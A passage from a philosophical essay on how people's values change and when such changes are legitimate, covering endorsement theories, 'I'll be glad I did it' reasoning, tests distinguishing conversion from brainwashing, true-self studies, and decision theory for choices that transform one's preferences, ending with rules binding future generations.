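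This can lead to a regress, because a desire about a desire can also be unwelcome. The unwilling addict might wish he were less puritanical about drugs, which would be a third-order desire, and he could have a fourth-order desire about that, and so on. Frankfurt answers that a person can end the series by identifying decisively with one of his desires, after which he sees no further question to ask. Frankfurt later compared this to checking a sum until one is satisfied with the answer. But checking a sum makes people more likely to find the right answer, and it is less clear what the addict would be getting right.

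Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are still only desires. If the addict's desires conflict, a desire about those desires just adds another to the conflict. Watson distinguished wanting something from judging it worthwhile. His example, which Smith later used, is an angry squash player who wants to hit his opponent but sees no value in doing so. The player's reluctance is therefore not just another urge.

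Watson's distinction gives a better account of inner conflict, but it doesn't help with the clinic's treatments, which change what patients judge worthwhile as well as what they want. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, points out that second-order preferences often change with first-order ones too. He asks when a person has to endorse a preference for it to count as autonomous, or self-governed. If they have to endorse it while they have it, an addict's preference for the drug counts even if the approval came with the addiction. If they have to endorse it beforehand, many parents' present priorities don't count, because they wouldn't have endorsed them before they had children.

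Christine Korsgaard gave endorsement its largest role in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). She starts from the fact that people can step back from a desire and ask whether to act on it. Having the desire doesn't settle that question, so they need a reason, and in her view a reason just is a consideration that survives this reflection. What survives depends on a person's practical identity, a description under which they value themselves, such as "mother" or "citizen". Her account is constitutive, meaning that endorsement makes a consideration a reason rather than indicating that it already was one.

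G. A. Cohen replied, in an essay published with Korsgaard's lectures, that a Mafioso can endorse a code that tells him to kill. Korsgaard accepted that the code gives him a real obligation. But she thought that anyone who values a particular identity must also value their own humanity, and then everyone else's. If the Mafioso reflected further, he would therefore see that he had to give up the role. Philosophers disagree about whether this argument works. If it does, it rules out a treatment that makes people murderous, but the patient in the waiting room could still choose either ambition or ease.

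### Being glad of it later

People appeal to later approval without any theory when they say "I'll be glad I did it". Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes deciding one evening whether to work on a paper or see a film. She knows that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow, and concludes that she should work. This looks like good reasoning. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

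1. If I do this, I will later prefer to have done it.
2. That preference will be reasonable, and won't come from misleading evidence.
3. If I will reasonably prefer something later, when I am in no worse a position to judge, I should prefer it now.
4. So I should prefer to do it now, and I should do it.

Harman calls the third step Reflection for Desires. It resembles a principle about beliefs that some philosophers accept. By that principle, if a woman knows that tomorrow she will reasonably think rain is likely, and that she will have at least as much evidence then as she has now, she should think so today, because her future self is a kind of expert.

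But suppose a fourteen-year-old is wondering whether to have a baby. If she has one, she will love her child and won't wish she had waited. Harman thinks this later preference will be perfectly reasonable, even if the mother admits that waiting would have made her own life much better. It doesn't follow that the girl should have a baby now, because her later preference will rest on love for a particular child, who doesn't exist yet. The third step is therefore false. Reasonable preferences can change with whom a person loves, whereas beliefs always aim at the truth, which stays the same from one day to the next.

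The girl will be glad either way, because if she waits she will love the child she has in her twenties. The reasoning can't always be right, since it would imply that she should both have a baby and wait. Harman also denies that both choices are reasonable, because future gladness doesn't make it reasonable to have a baby at fourteen. Choosing whichever option would leave her *more* glad is no better. In a footnote, Harman imagines Mary, who is barely managing with four children. If Mary has a fifth, she and the others will be considerably worse off. But because love is more passionate than prudence, she will be more intensely glad of her choice than if she had stopped at four.

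In the example of the paper, Harman should work, and will be glad she did, because working is the better option. Her later gladness is therefore a sign that working was already the better option. She lists several facts that would undermine this inference, including that the later preference will be unreasonable, that it will come from love, or that it will come from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become. In *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, Harman (2015) considers the related objection that parents' testimony about parenthood is unreliable because they are glad that their children exist.

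People can be attached to their own character in much the same way. Harman gives the example of someone who is a bit lazy and likes challenging authority. She knows that the army would make her tough and respectful, and that she would come to value these changes. Her gladness would come from having become that person, so it is a poor reason to enlist. The same is true of both groups of patients at the clinic.

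This diagnosis suits people who use later approval as evidence, because they can ask whether the approval comes from the merits of the choice or from an attachment the choice produced. It is less useful to a constitutive theorist. Harman says that the later preference can be reasonable even though the other option was better in every way the person should care about, and this claim requires a standard independent of the later preference. The fourteen-year-old's present wishes for an education and an easier life may supply one. A patient with no firm view about ambition may have no comparable wishes to appeal to.

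*Transforming Others* (Howard 2015) extends the argument to choices people make for others. An old clown from the Fratellini family reportedly told French television viewers that his father, "bless him", had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father correctly predicted this gratitude, that wouldn't have justified breaking his son's legs. Howard thinks such predictions can help justify a choice only if we compare the attitudes people would have in all the relevant possible futures, including those in which we choose differently.

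That comparison helps when both possible future selves favour the same choice. Suppose a girl will be glad later if her parents make her practise the piano, and will regret it if they let her stop. Both of her future selves favour practising. But if the clown's father had left his son's legs alone, the son would presumably have been glad of that too, and the comparison would end in a tie, as it did for the clinic. The father acted wrongly because he injured his child, and we can see that without asking any future self. Somebody could also produce agreement between the future selves artificially. If the clinic advertised ambition until everyone without it felt like a failure, even the easygoing patients might wish they had chosen differently.

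Howard also discusses Rawls's example of a psychiatrist who uses shock therapy to change a patient's philosophical beliefs. Rawls thought the patient's later approval was irrelevant. Howard thinks he dismisses this approval too quickly, because all our values have causes, and parents routinely shape their children's values without consent. She thinks it matters more whether the treatment simply implanted the approval or gave the patient values that the patient can now support with their own reasons. This distinction is sensible, but it doesn't separate the clinic's treatments, because an ambitious patient can give plenty of reasons why achievement matters.

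### Six tests of a legitimate change

If approval afterwards isn't enough to justify a change, perhaps the way the change came about can settle whether it was legitimate. Three examples show how the usual tests work. The first is Carlsmith's novel, which contains no falsehoods or bad logic but regularly turns altruists into egoists. In the second, a firm atheist named Martin starts going to a church for the music, makes friends there, listens to the sermons and after two years finds that he believes. In the third, a cult isolates a woman, keeps her short of sleep and repeats its doctrine until she accepts it.

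| Test | The novel | Martin's conversion | The cult |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person approved beforehand | fails | fails | fails, unless she asked for it |
| They approved of each small step | can pass | passes | can pass, if the cult is patient |
| Nobody deceived them | passes | passes, if the preacher is sincere | can pass, if the leaders are sincere |
| The method depends on the content | passes | partly | fails |
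| They wouldn't disown the history | passes | passes | depends on whether she can still reflect |
| They can reverse the change | in theory | in theory | sometimes |

**Approval beforehand** gives the verdict most people want on the novel and the cult. But it rules out Martin's conversion and every other change of heart that people didn't want before it happened. A slaveholder who became an abolitionist, but would have refused the change beforehand, would have to count his new values as illegitimate. The test also allows brainwashing that somebody requests, as a man tired of his doubts might ask the cult to remove them.

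Requiring **approval at each step** would allow Martin's change, since he was happy to go back every Sunday. But it would wrongly exclude someone who converted in an instant, as Saint Paul is supposed to have done. It would also allow too much. The novel's reader may finish each chapter wanting the next, and a cult can recruit someone with a free dinner, then a weekend in the country, then a month. By the time the recruit has to approve of something alarming, the earlier steps have already changed her.

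Requiring **the absence of deception** excludes many real cults, which lie about who they are and what they want. But a cult leader may believe everything they teach, and depriving recruits of sleep doesn't require lying to them. One could also require the resulting beliefs to be true, but then nobody could judge Martin's conversion without first deciding whether God exists. The novel passes with or without the truth requirement, because Carlsmith stipulates that it contains nothing false.

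**Sensitivity to content** is best at identifying what is wrong with the cult. Isolation and exhaustion could have made the woman accept almost any doctrine, so her new belief depends little on the doctrine's content. The novel changes its reader only through its content. Martin is an intermediate case, because he was moved by sermons about Christianity but also by music and friendship, which he could have found in another religion. The test makes his change look more suspect than it seems to be, and does the same to people's love of their home town.

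The philosopher John Christman proposed in 1991, and later revised, a test based on **a history the person wouldn't disown**. Roughly, a desire is a woman's own if she wouldn't have resisted its development had she paid attention to the process. Her thinking must also be minimally rational and free of self-deception and of influences that impair her ability to reflect. This explains what is wrong with a cult whose members would be horrified to learn why they were kept short of sleep. But a more thorough cult could teach its members to be grateful for the lost sleep. Christman can reply that their reflection is impaired, and in many cases it surely is. To apply the test to the novel's reader, however, we would need to know whether the book has damaged her judgement or improved it, which is what we hoped to learn from the test.

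**Reversibility** bears more on how risky a change is than on whether it is legitimate. The Dutch patient who loved Johnny Cash only while his electrodes were working had the advantage of being able to compare both states. But a drug that made a man cruel for a weekend wouldn't be legitimate just because it wore off, and learning that slaves suffer is legitimate even though it is hard to unlearn. The test also depends on whether "reversible" means that going back is possible or that the changed person might choose it. The egoist could read other books, but she may see no reason to look for one that would make her altruistic again.

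If we require both honesty and sensitivity to content, and add Christman's condition about impaired reflection, we exclude most brainwashing. We probably accept Martin's case, and we also accept the novel. People who think accepting the novel is a mistake usually object to the values its readers end up with, since they would be unlikely to complain about an equally honest book that turned egoists into altruists.

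These tests are better at showing whether someone has been wronged than whether her new values are good for her. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to push someone into adopting a child. She comes to love the child, and when she learns about the campaign, she says she is happy it happened. The government's methods therefore pass Thaler and Sunstein's requirement that people be better off "as judged by themselves". They were still an outrageous way to treat her, and she can say so without ceasing to love her child. By contrast, nobody wrongs a woman who finds the egoist novel in a library, so the only question in her case is whether her new values are good for her.

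### What people call the true self

Readers of *A Christmas Carol* tend to think that Scrooge discovers his real nature, even though ghosts frighten him into generosity. Psychologists have tested whether people generally see a change as authentic when they think it is good. In 2014, George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe gave 130 people short descriptions of someone whose behaviour had changed. Participants said whether each change came from the person's true self (the deepest part of their being) or their surface self (what they had learned from society or other people). They were more likely to choose the true self when the change was morally good.

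Lee and Feldman repeated the study with 803 Americans, who rated how true the person who had changed was now being to their deepest self. On a nine-point scale, good changes averaged 6.81, bad changes 5.23, and morally neutral ones, such as switching from one kind of computer to another, 5.74. Among those who read about somebody overcoming alcoholism, 65 percent attributed the change to the true self, compared with 35 percent of those who read about somebody becoming an alcoholic. The overall effect on the choice between true and surface self accounted for about half as much of the variation in answers as in the original study (0.20 compared with 0.39), but it was still large.

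The pattern held for six of the eight moral changes that Lee and Feldman tested. Whether the change was for better or worse made no clear difference for a romantic partner, and the pattern reversed for a boss. 59 percent of participants traced the boss's change for the worse to the true self, but only 44 percent did so for the change for the better. Perhaps people suspect bosses of being nice for the sake of appearances.

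A second study used changes that liberals and conservatives see differently. Some fitted conservative values, such as an atheist becoming religious or a promiscuous person becoming monogamous. Others fitted liberal values, such as a sexist coming to treat men and women as equals. Lee and Feldman again used a nine-point scale to ask how far each change came from something that had always been deep within the person.

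| | Changes that fit liberal values | Changes that fit conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

The original study, with 201 people, found the same pattern, but it was much weaker. Newman and his co-authors also asked about a Christian who is attracted to men but believes that homosexuality is wrong. Liberals were more likely to say that the attraction reflected his true self, and conservatives were more likely to say that the belief did. The same conflict made Goodin's rule about repeated attempts to change oneself unsafe, and people seem to settle it according to their own values.

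The experiments don't show that everyone's judgements of authenticity are mistaken. A value realist could say that people are naturally able to recognise what is good, so a change for the better is more likely to come from within. But a liberal and a conservative who disagree about whether a change is authentic can't both be right. The descriptions also gave little detail about how the changes had happened, so participants had little to go on except whether they liked the result. If they had known that one person changed after a year of thought and another after a month in a cult, they might have relied less on their own values. Even so, anyone who defends a change by calling it authentic should check whether they would say the same about a change in the opposite direction.

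### A society that approves of its own values

The same problem arises with upbringing, which everybody has had. Suppose that one society raises its children to care most about honour, and another raises them to care most about kindness. Most adults in each society are grateful to their parents and feel sorry for children raised in the other. Their opinions follow the same pattern as those of the patients at the clinic, so each society's approval of its own values doesn't show that either set is better.

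Most of the tests are hard to apply to upbringing. Babies can't approve beforehand, and children can absorb very different values depending on who raises them, so every upbringing does badly on the test of sensitivity to content. As Howard's reply to Rawls implies, we can't dismiss people's values just because somebody taught them, or no values would be left. The tests for deception and impaired reflection are more useful. It counts against the honour society if its schools teach that people in the kindness society are secretly miserable, or if it punishes children for asking questions.

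Bernard Williams suggested another test for societies in which some people have power over others. If the weak accept a justification of the powerful's position only because the powerful have made them accept it, their acceptance doesn't count. This is Rawls's objection to the psychiatrist on a larger scale. It is relevant to some cases of adaptive preferences, such as the village woman who believes that a good wife eats last, if the men who eat first taught her this. But democracies also teach children to value democracy, in compulsory schools. A defender of democracy has to show that people would accept the case for it without that pressure, which is easier if the schools also teach the case against it.

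Approval would be better evidence if people raised in bad societies usually disapproved of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95 percent of people raised in a good society approve of its values, and so do 90 percent of people raised in a bad one. An outsider who thinks a society is equally likely to be good or bad, and then meets a random member who approves of its values, should raise their estimate that it is good from 50 percent to only about 51 percent. If that member disapproves, the outsider should lower the estimate to about 33 percent. Dissent is more informative because it is rarer, but only if dissenters feel free to speak. Where everyone has learned to keep quiet, a survey might find 100 percent approval in either kind of society.

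It also matters which dissenters the outsider asks. A woman who left the village for the city ten years ago may now think it disgraceful that wives eat last, but living in the city may have changed her values, and she may be judging the village as the ambitious patients judge the easygoing ones. An objection from a woman who has never left is better evidence, because she had the same upbringing as her neighbours and still disapproves.

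## Choosing when the choice will change one's values

The woman who left the village now judges it by values she picked up in the city. If she had foreseen this, she would have had to choose which values to base her decision on. Staying might have looked better by the values she had at home, and leaving by the values she would acquire. Emigrants, police recruits and people thinking about having a child can face the same problem.

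### Whose utilities

Expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, tells people to pick the option a with the highest value of

> EU(a) = Σ P(o given a) × U(o)

P(o given a) is how likely the person thinks outcome o is if she does a. U(o) is her utility for o, or how much she values it, and Σ sums over all possible outcomes. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella weighs the chance of rain against the nuisance of carrying it. She can safely assume that she will dislike getting wet as much at the end of the walk as at the start.

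Iris, who is deciding whether to have a child, can't assume anything like that. Suppose she is sure how each option would turn out, so we can ignore the probabilities, and she has the following utilities.

| | Iris now | Iris later, as a parent | Iris later, childless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parenthood | 4 | 9 | 4 |
| Childlessness | 7 | 4 | 7 |

Childlessness scores higher in the first column and parenthood in the second. The formula requires a single set of utilities but doesn't determine which set Iris should use.

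Some philosophers think the answer is easy. *Preference Change* (Strohmaier and Messerli, 2023) quotes Yoaav Isaacs, who tells people to use their current beliefs and current utilities. A defender of this rule can add that Iris's current utilities should already include any concern she has for what she will want later. But people can also object to what they will later want. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, Luke loves his work and resents that he will one day prefer fishing. He might save less money now so that he can't retire, and Isaacs's rule would support that choice.

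The best-known case of this kind is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in a few years. He is a socialist and wants the peasants to have the land, but he knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of him as no longer existing. In middle age he does ask. His wife may feel that she made her promise to a different man, and that the older man can't release her from it. Isaacs's rule supports both the young man's decision to sign the document and the older man's wish to revoke it.

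### An average over one's selves

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, began thinking about the problem while trying to decide whether to adopt a child. He treats a person as a group of successive selves, one of whom currently makes the decisions for all of them. That self should use its own beliefs, provided they are reasonable, because all the selves want the decision to rest on the truth. But the others could fairly complain if it counted only its own wants. It should therefore score each outcome with a weighted average:

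> U(o) = w₁U₁(o) + w₂U₂(o) + … + wₙUₙ(o)

U₁ to Uₙ are the utilities of the past, present and future selves who would exist if o happened, and the weights w₁ to wₙ add up to 1.

If Iris ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of w, childlessness scores 7, because she would rate it at 7 both now and later. Parenthood scores

> 4w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 5w

This is more than 7 only if w is below 0.4. With a weight of 0.3 on her present self, parenthood scores 7.5 against 7, and with equal weights it scores 6.5 against 7. So it can be rational for Iris to have a child she doesn't now want, but only if she gives more weight to the mother she would become than to her present self.

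Pettigrew thinks past selves sometimes deserve some weight too. If a woman has a comfortable career because she gave up her twenties to train for it, he thinks she may owe it to her younger self to give some weight to what she wanted then.

### Putting the selves on one scale

The result depends on measuring both selves' utilities on the same scale. As with temperature, the zero point and the size of a unit are conventions. If we halve the later parent's scores, from 9 and 4 to 4.5 and 2, they represent the same preferences. But parenthood now scores 4 for one self and 4.5 for the other, so it ranks below childlessness whatever the weights.

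Moving the zero point of the parent's scale can also change the result. If we subtract 3 from both of her scores, she rates parenthood at 6, and it loses again. In an ordinary committee, the same members judge every option, so the subtraction would lower every option equally and wouldn't affect which one wins. But Iris the parent exists only if Iris has a child, so here it lowers only the score for parenthood.

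Economists sometimes fix the scale by setting everybody's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1. Pettigrew rejects this because a man could then raise his utility for lemon ice cream just by imagining a worse form of torture. He relies instead on people's ability to compare changes in their values with differences they already know. Looking back after becoming a parent, Iris might judge that she values parenthood more than she used to, by as much as she once preferred a childless life with friends to one without. If her earlier self scored those lives at 7 and 2, parenthood has risen 5 points, from 4 to 9. She might also judge that childlessness has fallen by as much as she once preferred it to parenthood, which is 3 points, from 7 to 4. Those two judgements fix the zero and the unit of the scale.

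This is a sensible way to compare the selves afterwards, if memory is good enough. But Iris has to decide now, before the self who could make these judgements exists. She could ask other parents how their values changed, but she would then have to compare her own scale with a stranger's, which is the harder problem Pettigrew hoped to avoid.

### What the weights leave open

The theory's recommendations depend mostly on the weights given to different selves, and the theory hardly restricts those weights. In her *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves* (Burri 2022), Susanne Burri argues that this makes it much less useful as a guide to decisions. She discusses Fernando, whose pension scheme offers him a binding option to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities. He likes the idea now, but knows that once he retires he will want to spend the money on portraits of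 himself and his pets. Pettigrew thinks he should sign up, roughly because people may give more weight to selves who share more of their memories and values. Burri then imagines Fernanda, who wants the portraits now and will prefer charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit herself to the portraits.

Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but it doesn't supply the judgement that charity is better than portraits. Fernanda can't settle the matter by consulting her own wants either, because her two selves want different things. Burri still recommends Pettigrew's book, since she doubts any work in decision theory could do much better.

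Favouring the self who is deciding can also lead someone to pay to undo his own earlier choice. Suppose that giving the land away scores 10 for the young nobleman and 2 for the older one, that keeping it scores 3 and 9, and that whichever of them is deciding gives his own scores a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3. The young man scores giving at 7.6 and keeping at 4.8, so he signs. The older man scores giving at 4.4 and keeping at 7.2, so he tries to get out of it. If each has to pay a lawyer, they will end up where they started but with less money, like the gin drinker who kept paying to swap his drinks. Pettigrew considers a similar objection from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, and replies that being exploitable in this way doesn't make a person irrational. This is easier to accept if the two men really are like different people, as the nobleman told his wife.

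Our reaction may also depend partly on the socialism. If a young reactionary tied up his estate so that his kinder older self couldn't help the peasants, few people would admire his loyalty to his ideals.

Pettigrew points out that his formula can give different answers depending on how finely we describe the outcomes. Having a child might score higher than not having one when it is treated as a single outcome, but lower when the calculation separates quiet children from boisterous ones. He proposes describing outcomes in enough detail to include everything that any of the selves will ever care about, which is difficult for someone who doesn't yet know what she will care about.

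### Letting each self judge its own life

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, asks the narrower question of what makes one possible life better for a person than another. He answers by comparing how much she would favour each life if she were living it, ignoring what she would think of the lives she didn't lead.

He applies this to someone who will regret either choice. If she marries, she will become a perfectionist about marriage and wish she were single, but if she stays single, she will have lower standards and wish she were married. Suppose that as a wife she would rate marriage at −2 and single life at 0, and that as a single woman she would rate them at 8 and 6. She would prefer the other life either way, but she would rate the life she was leading at −2 if married and 6 if single, so single life is better for her.

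Another of his cases shows why comparative preferences can mislead. If a person led the first of two lives, she would rate both at −20, and if she led the second, she would rate both at 20. Either way she would be indifferent between them, but she would detest the first life if she led it and love the second, so it would be absurd to call them equally good for her.

Bykvist doubts that idealising would make a person's possible selves agree. Telling the single woman that she wouldn't enjoy marriage helps if her wish to be married is conditional on her liking it, but ideals aren't conditional in this way. Someone who values honesty wants to be honest in the future even if she no longer cares about it by then, so she may still disagree with her dishonest later self when both are fully informed.

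For Iris, Bykvist's principle favours parenthood by 9 to 7, as does Pettigrew's formula when her present self has no weight. But the principle makes changing one's values too attractive. A treatment that made Iris love counting blades of grass, at a score of 10, would beat both of her options. Pettigrew raises this objection against a related view with the example of Aneri, who could become a conservation officer and keep her values, or join the police and come to value conformity much more. On that view, she must join the police if the work would suit her new values even slightly better than conservation would suit her present ones, however much she would have to change.

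Bykvist can reply that he is describing what is good for people, and that they may have other reasons to stay as they are. His model also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life, so it doesn't cover the conflict between Iris now and Iris in ten years. He says a complete theory would have to cover such conflicts.

### Experiences nobody can preview

The philosopher L. A. Paul would object to the 9 in Iris's table. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences change people's central preferences and also teach them what something is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way. She thinks having a child often does both. People usually make big choices by imagining how each life would feel, but Iris can't imagine her life as a parent well enough to put a number on it.

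Paul's solution is for Iris to ask instead how much she wants to find out what being a parent is like and who she would become. She can answer that without predicting what she would find. Strohmaier and Messerli see a tension here, because Paul thinks that authentic choices require imagining the outcomes, but choosing for the sake of discovery doesn't involve imagining them.

Iris may also be able to learn more from other people's experience than Paul allows. Pettigrew suggests treating a future utility as another uncertainty. In Strohmaier and Messerli's example, 40 percent of parents rate parenthood at 2 and the rest at 4, so a person who resembles them can expect a value of 3.2. Paul replies that such averages are too coarse for anyone to learn from them what their own life would be like. This is true, but doctors and insurers often make reasonable decisions with coarse averages. Strohmaier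 and Messerli also cite a study co-written by Messerli, which found that people mispredict their happiness about as badly for ordinary events as for transformative ones. If that is right, parenthood may be less special than Paul thinks, but the finding gives little reason to trust Iris's forecast.

People can sometimes rank their options without knowing what a new experience will be like. Kevin Reuter and Messerli describe a choice in which a partner's wishes count for 40 percent, money for 35 percent and what parenthood is like for 25 percent. If the partner badly wants a child and money favours neither option, having a child scores at least 0.575 and not having one at most 0.425, however bad parenthood turns out to be. When they asked people how much these considerations mattered, people usually gave the experience a small enough weight to allow this kind of ranking. Vladimir Chituc and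 colleagues replied that people may give it a small weight only because it is hard to evaluate.

McQueen (2017), in *Choosing to be changed*, objects to Paul's emphasis on experience. He imagines Julia, a doctor from a small English town, deciding whether to work in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She could go out of curiosity about how it would change her, or because she is already committed to treating people who need it. The second reason would hold up however the experience changed her. He thinks people should decide whether to have a child mainly by considering what they already value and whom their choice will affect, and that wanting to see what happens would be a weak explanation to give the child.

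This is good advice for Julia, whose commitments point in one direction. It is less useful to Iris if she is committed both to her friends and to the idea of a family. It also fully supports the young nobleman, and would equally support his reactionary counterpart. Commitments help people who have good reason to trust them, but not everyone has such a reason.

### Opting, drifting and aspiring

Edna Ullmann-Margalit discussed these choices before Paul did, in *Big Decisions: Opting, Converting, Drifting* (2006). A person opts when she knowingly makes an irreversible choice that will transform her and leave her thinking about the life she turned down. Ullmann-Margalit doubted that such a choice could be rational in the usual sense, because it may change the standards by which the person judges it. She noticed that people often drift instead. A couple might move in together, take a bigger flat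 because it is cheap, then choose one near a school, without ever deciding to become parents.

People who drift can avoid a question they may be unable to answer, and they can turn back after each step. But small steps can add up, as they do in reflection, and take the couple somewhere neither of them would have chosen at the start.

Strohmaier and Messerli also credit Ullmann-Margalit with proposing that people should consult their preferences about their preferences. Pettigrew thinks this works for someone like Giang, who values only seriousness but wishes he were a bit more frivolous, and so has a reason to spend time with a livelier friend. He doesn't think it works in general, because these higher preferences can change along with the rest, as the clinic's patients showed. In a review also titled *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Strohmaier (2021) complains that Pettigrew gave the idea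 only three pages.

Agnes Callard is interested in people who, unlike Giang, don't quite know what they would like to value. In *The Problem of Self-Creation*, Callard (2018) starts from a dilemma she adapts from the philosopher Galen Strawson. If a person's new value follows from the ones she already has, she is only working out what she valued all along. If it doesn't follow, it seems to be something that happened to her, not something she did.

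Callard thinks aspiration escapes the dilemma. Suppose Omar finds opera boring but suspects he is missing something. He keeps going, partly for the dinners with friends afterwards and partly for whatever opera lovers hear in it. He can't fully state the second reason, because he would have to love opera already to understand it. Callard says he is taking guidance from the person he is trying to become. His present desires cause his efforts, so the future isn't causing the past, but whether those efforts succeed depends on a standard he only partly grasps. She thinks approval can't provide this guidance, since people can approve of a value only from the standpoint of values they already have.

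This describes many prospective parents better than a table of utilities does. Someone who spends years looking after her nieces before she adopts is learning to value parenthood, and she can stop if she doesn't come to value it. But Iris can't use the account to decide whether to aspire to parenthood. People can also aspire to become hardened gangsters, and may be guided by the values they will have as gangsters. Callard describes aspiration as a way of learning about value, which suggests that people can be right or wrong about what is valuable. Someone who thinks that reflective preferences *make* things valuable would need another way to distinguish Omar from the apprentice gangster.

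### How well people foresee the change

All these methods work better if people can predict how their values will change. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. In one study, about 2,700 people rated how important values such as success and security were to them. Some then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to answer ten years later. If memories and predictions were both accurate, the changes that 30-year-olds predicted would on average match the changes that 40-year-olds remembered. Instead, at every age, people remembered more change than people ten years younger predicted.

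In a smaller study of 170 people, participants would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see now the band that was their favourite ten years ago. This suggests that people pay too much for a future opportunity to satisfy a present taste. The young nobleman might make the same mistake if his ideals were like a taste in music.

The main weakness of the evidence on values is that it compares different people and relies on memory. The gap between remembered and predicted change would also appear if people predicted the future well but exaggerated how much they had changed. For personality, the researchers could partly check this against a separate survey that tested the same group of Americans twice, about ten years apart. The actual change was close to what people remembered and larger than what they predicted. The researchers had no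 such check for values. In 2022, Brian Haas and Kazufumi Omura found a larger gap for personality and life satisfaction among Americans than among Japanese people. They also found that Americans took a more negative view of their past, so part of the gap may come from how people remember.

Predictions of little change may also reflect uncertainty about the direction of change rather than overconfidence. Suppose Iris rates the importance of tradition at 5 out of 7, and is equally likely to rate it at 3 or at 7 in ten years. Her best single guess is 5, which looks like a prediction of no change even though she is certain to change by 2 points.

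The studies covered ordinary ageing, so they don't show how wrong Iris is about parenthood, but they give her a reason to consider other people's experiences as well as her own imagination. Strohmaier and Messerli cite an estimate that about a fifth of parents regret becoming parents. If Iris gives herself a 20 percent chance of still rating parenthood at 4 once she has a child, her later self's expected score for it drops from 9 to 8. Parenthood then scores higher overall only if she gives her present self a weight below 0.25.

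### Making rules for people with other values

*Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short essay by Pettigrew published by Open for Debate, notes that societies face a related problem when they try to shape humanity's far future. Suppose people in some country love wilderness and adopt a constitutional ban on building on half the land. Their grandchildren may care less about wilderness and want cheaper homes. If the founders go by their own values, they will do as the nobleman did and make the ban as hard to repeal as they can.

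*How should we treat our future selves?* (Viganò 2023) offers a more promising model. Viganò points out that a person's present self has power over later selves only because it comes first, which doesn't give it a greater claim. She therefore gives later selves a right to an "open present", adapted from Joel Feinberg's idea that children have a right to an open future. A young athlete may train as hard as she likes, but she should also get an education, because in ten years she may no longer care about sport. The present self can pursue its own values as long as it protects things like health, schooling, an income and the freedom to think critically, which a later self would need to pursue almost any other values.

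For the founders, this favours protecting the wilderness by an ordinary law. Keeping a forest leaves the grandchildren free to build on it, whereas they couldn't easily bring back an ancient forest once it had been cut down. A ban that the grandchildren couldn't repeal would take that freedom away and be a small case of lock-in.

The comparison with one person fails because a group's choice can burden people other than those who make it. If Iris gives up evenings with her friends and comes to love being a parent, the person who makes the sacrifice also benefits, at least on the ordinary view of what a person is. When the founders make housing expensive, other people pay the higher rent. A person may sometimes be stubborn when only she will be worse off later, but this doesn't give her a right to be stubborn when other people will be.

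Pettigrew's reason for favouring nearby selves doesn't carry over well either. Iris shares memories and plans with herself at forty, but the founders share no memories, and perhaps few values, with people born in 200 years. If weights depended on such connections, distant generations would count for almost nothing, even though a polluted river would make them as ill as it would make the founders.

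A generation also contains people who disagree, and it overlaps with the next one. The founders' children can argue with them and later vote against them, which a future self can't do. Their grandchildren won't have a single set of values to average. The founders' rules on housing and schools will also affect how many grandchildren there are and what they grow up to want. Bykvist's principle would be dangerous here, because it would reward a generation for raising successors who were delighted with very little.

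Leaving everything open isn't safe either. If Omar gives up on opera, he is the one who misses it, but if a later majority brings back slavery, the people it enslaves will be successors too, and they will have few choices left. This gives the founders a reason to make some basic rights harder to repeal than a building ban. They would be protecting some successors from others, which doesn't require their own values to outrank their successors'.
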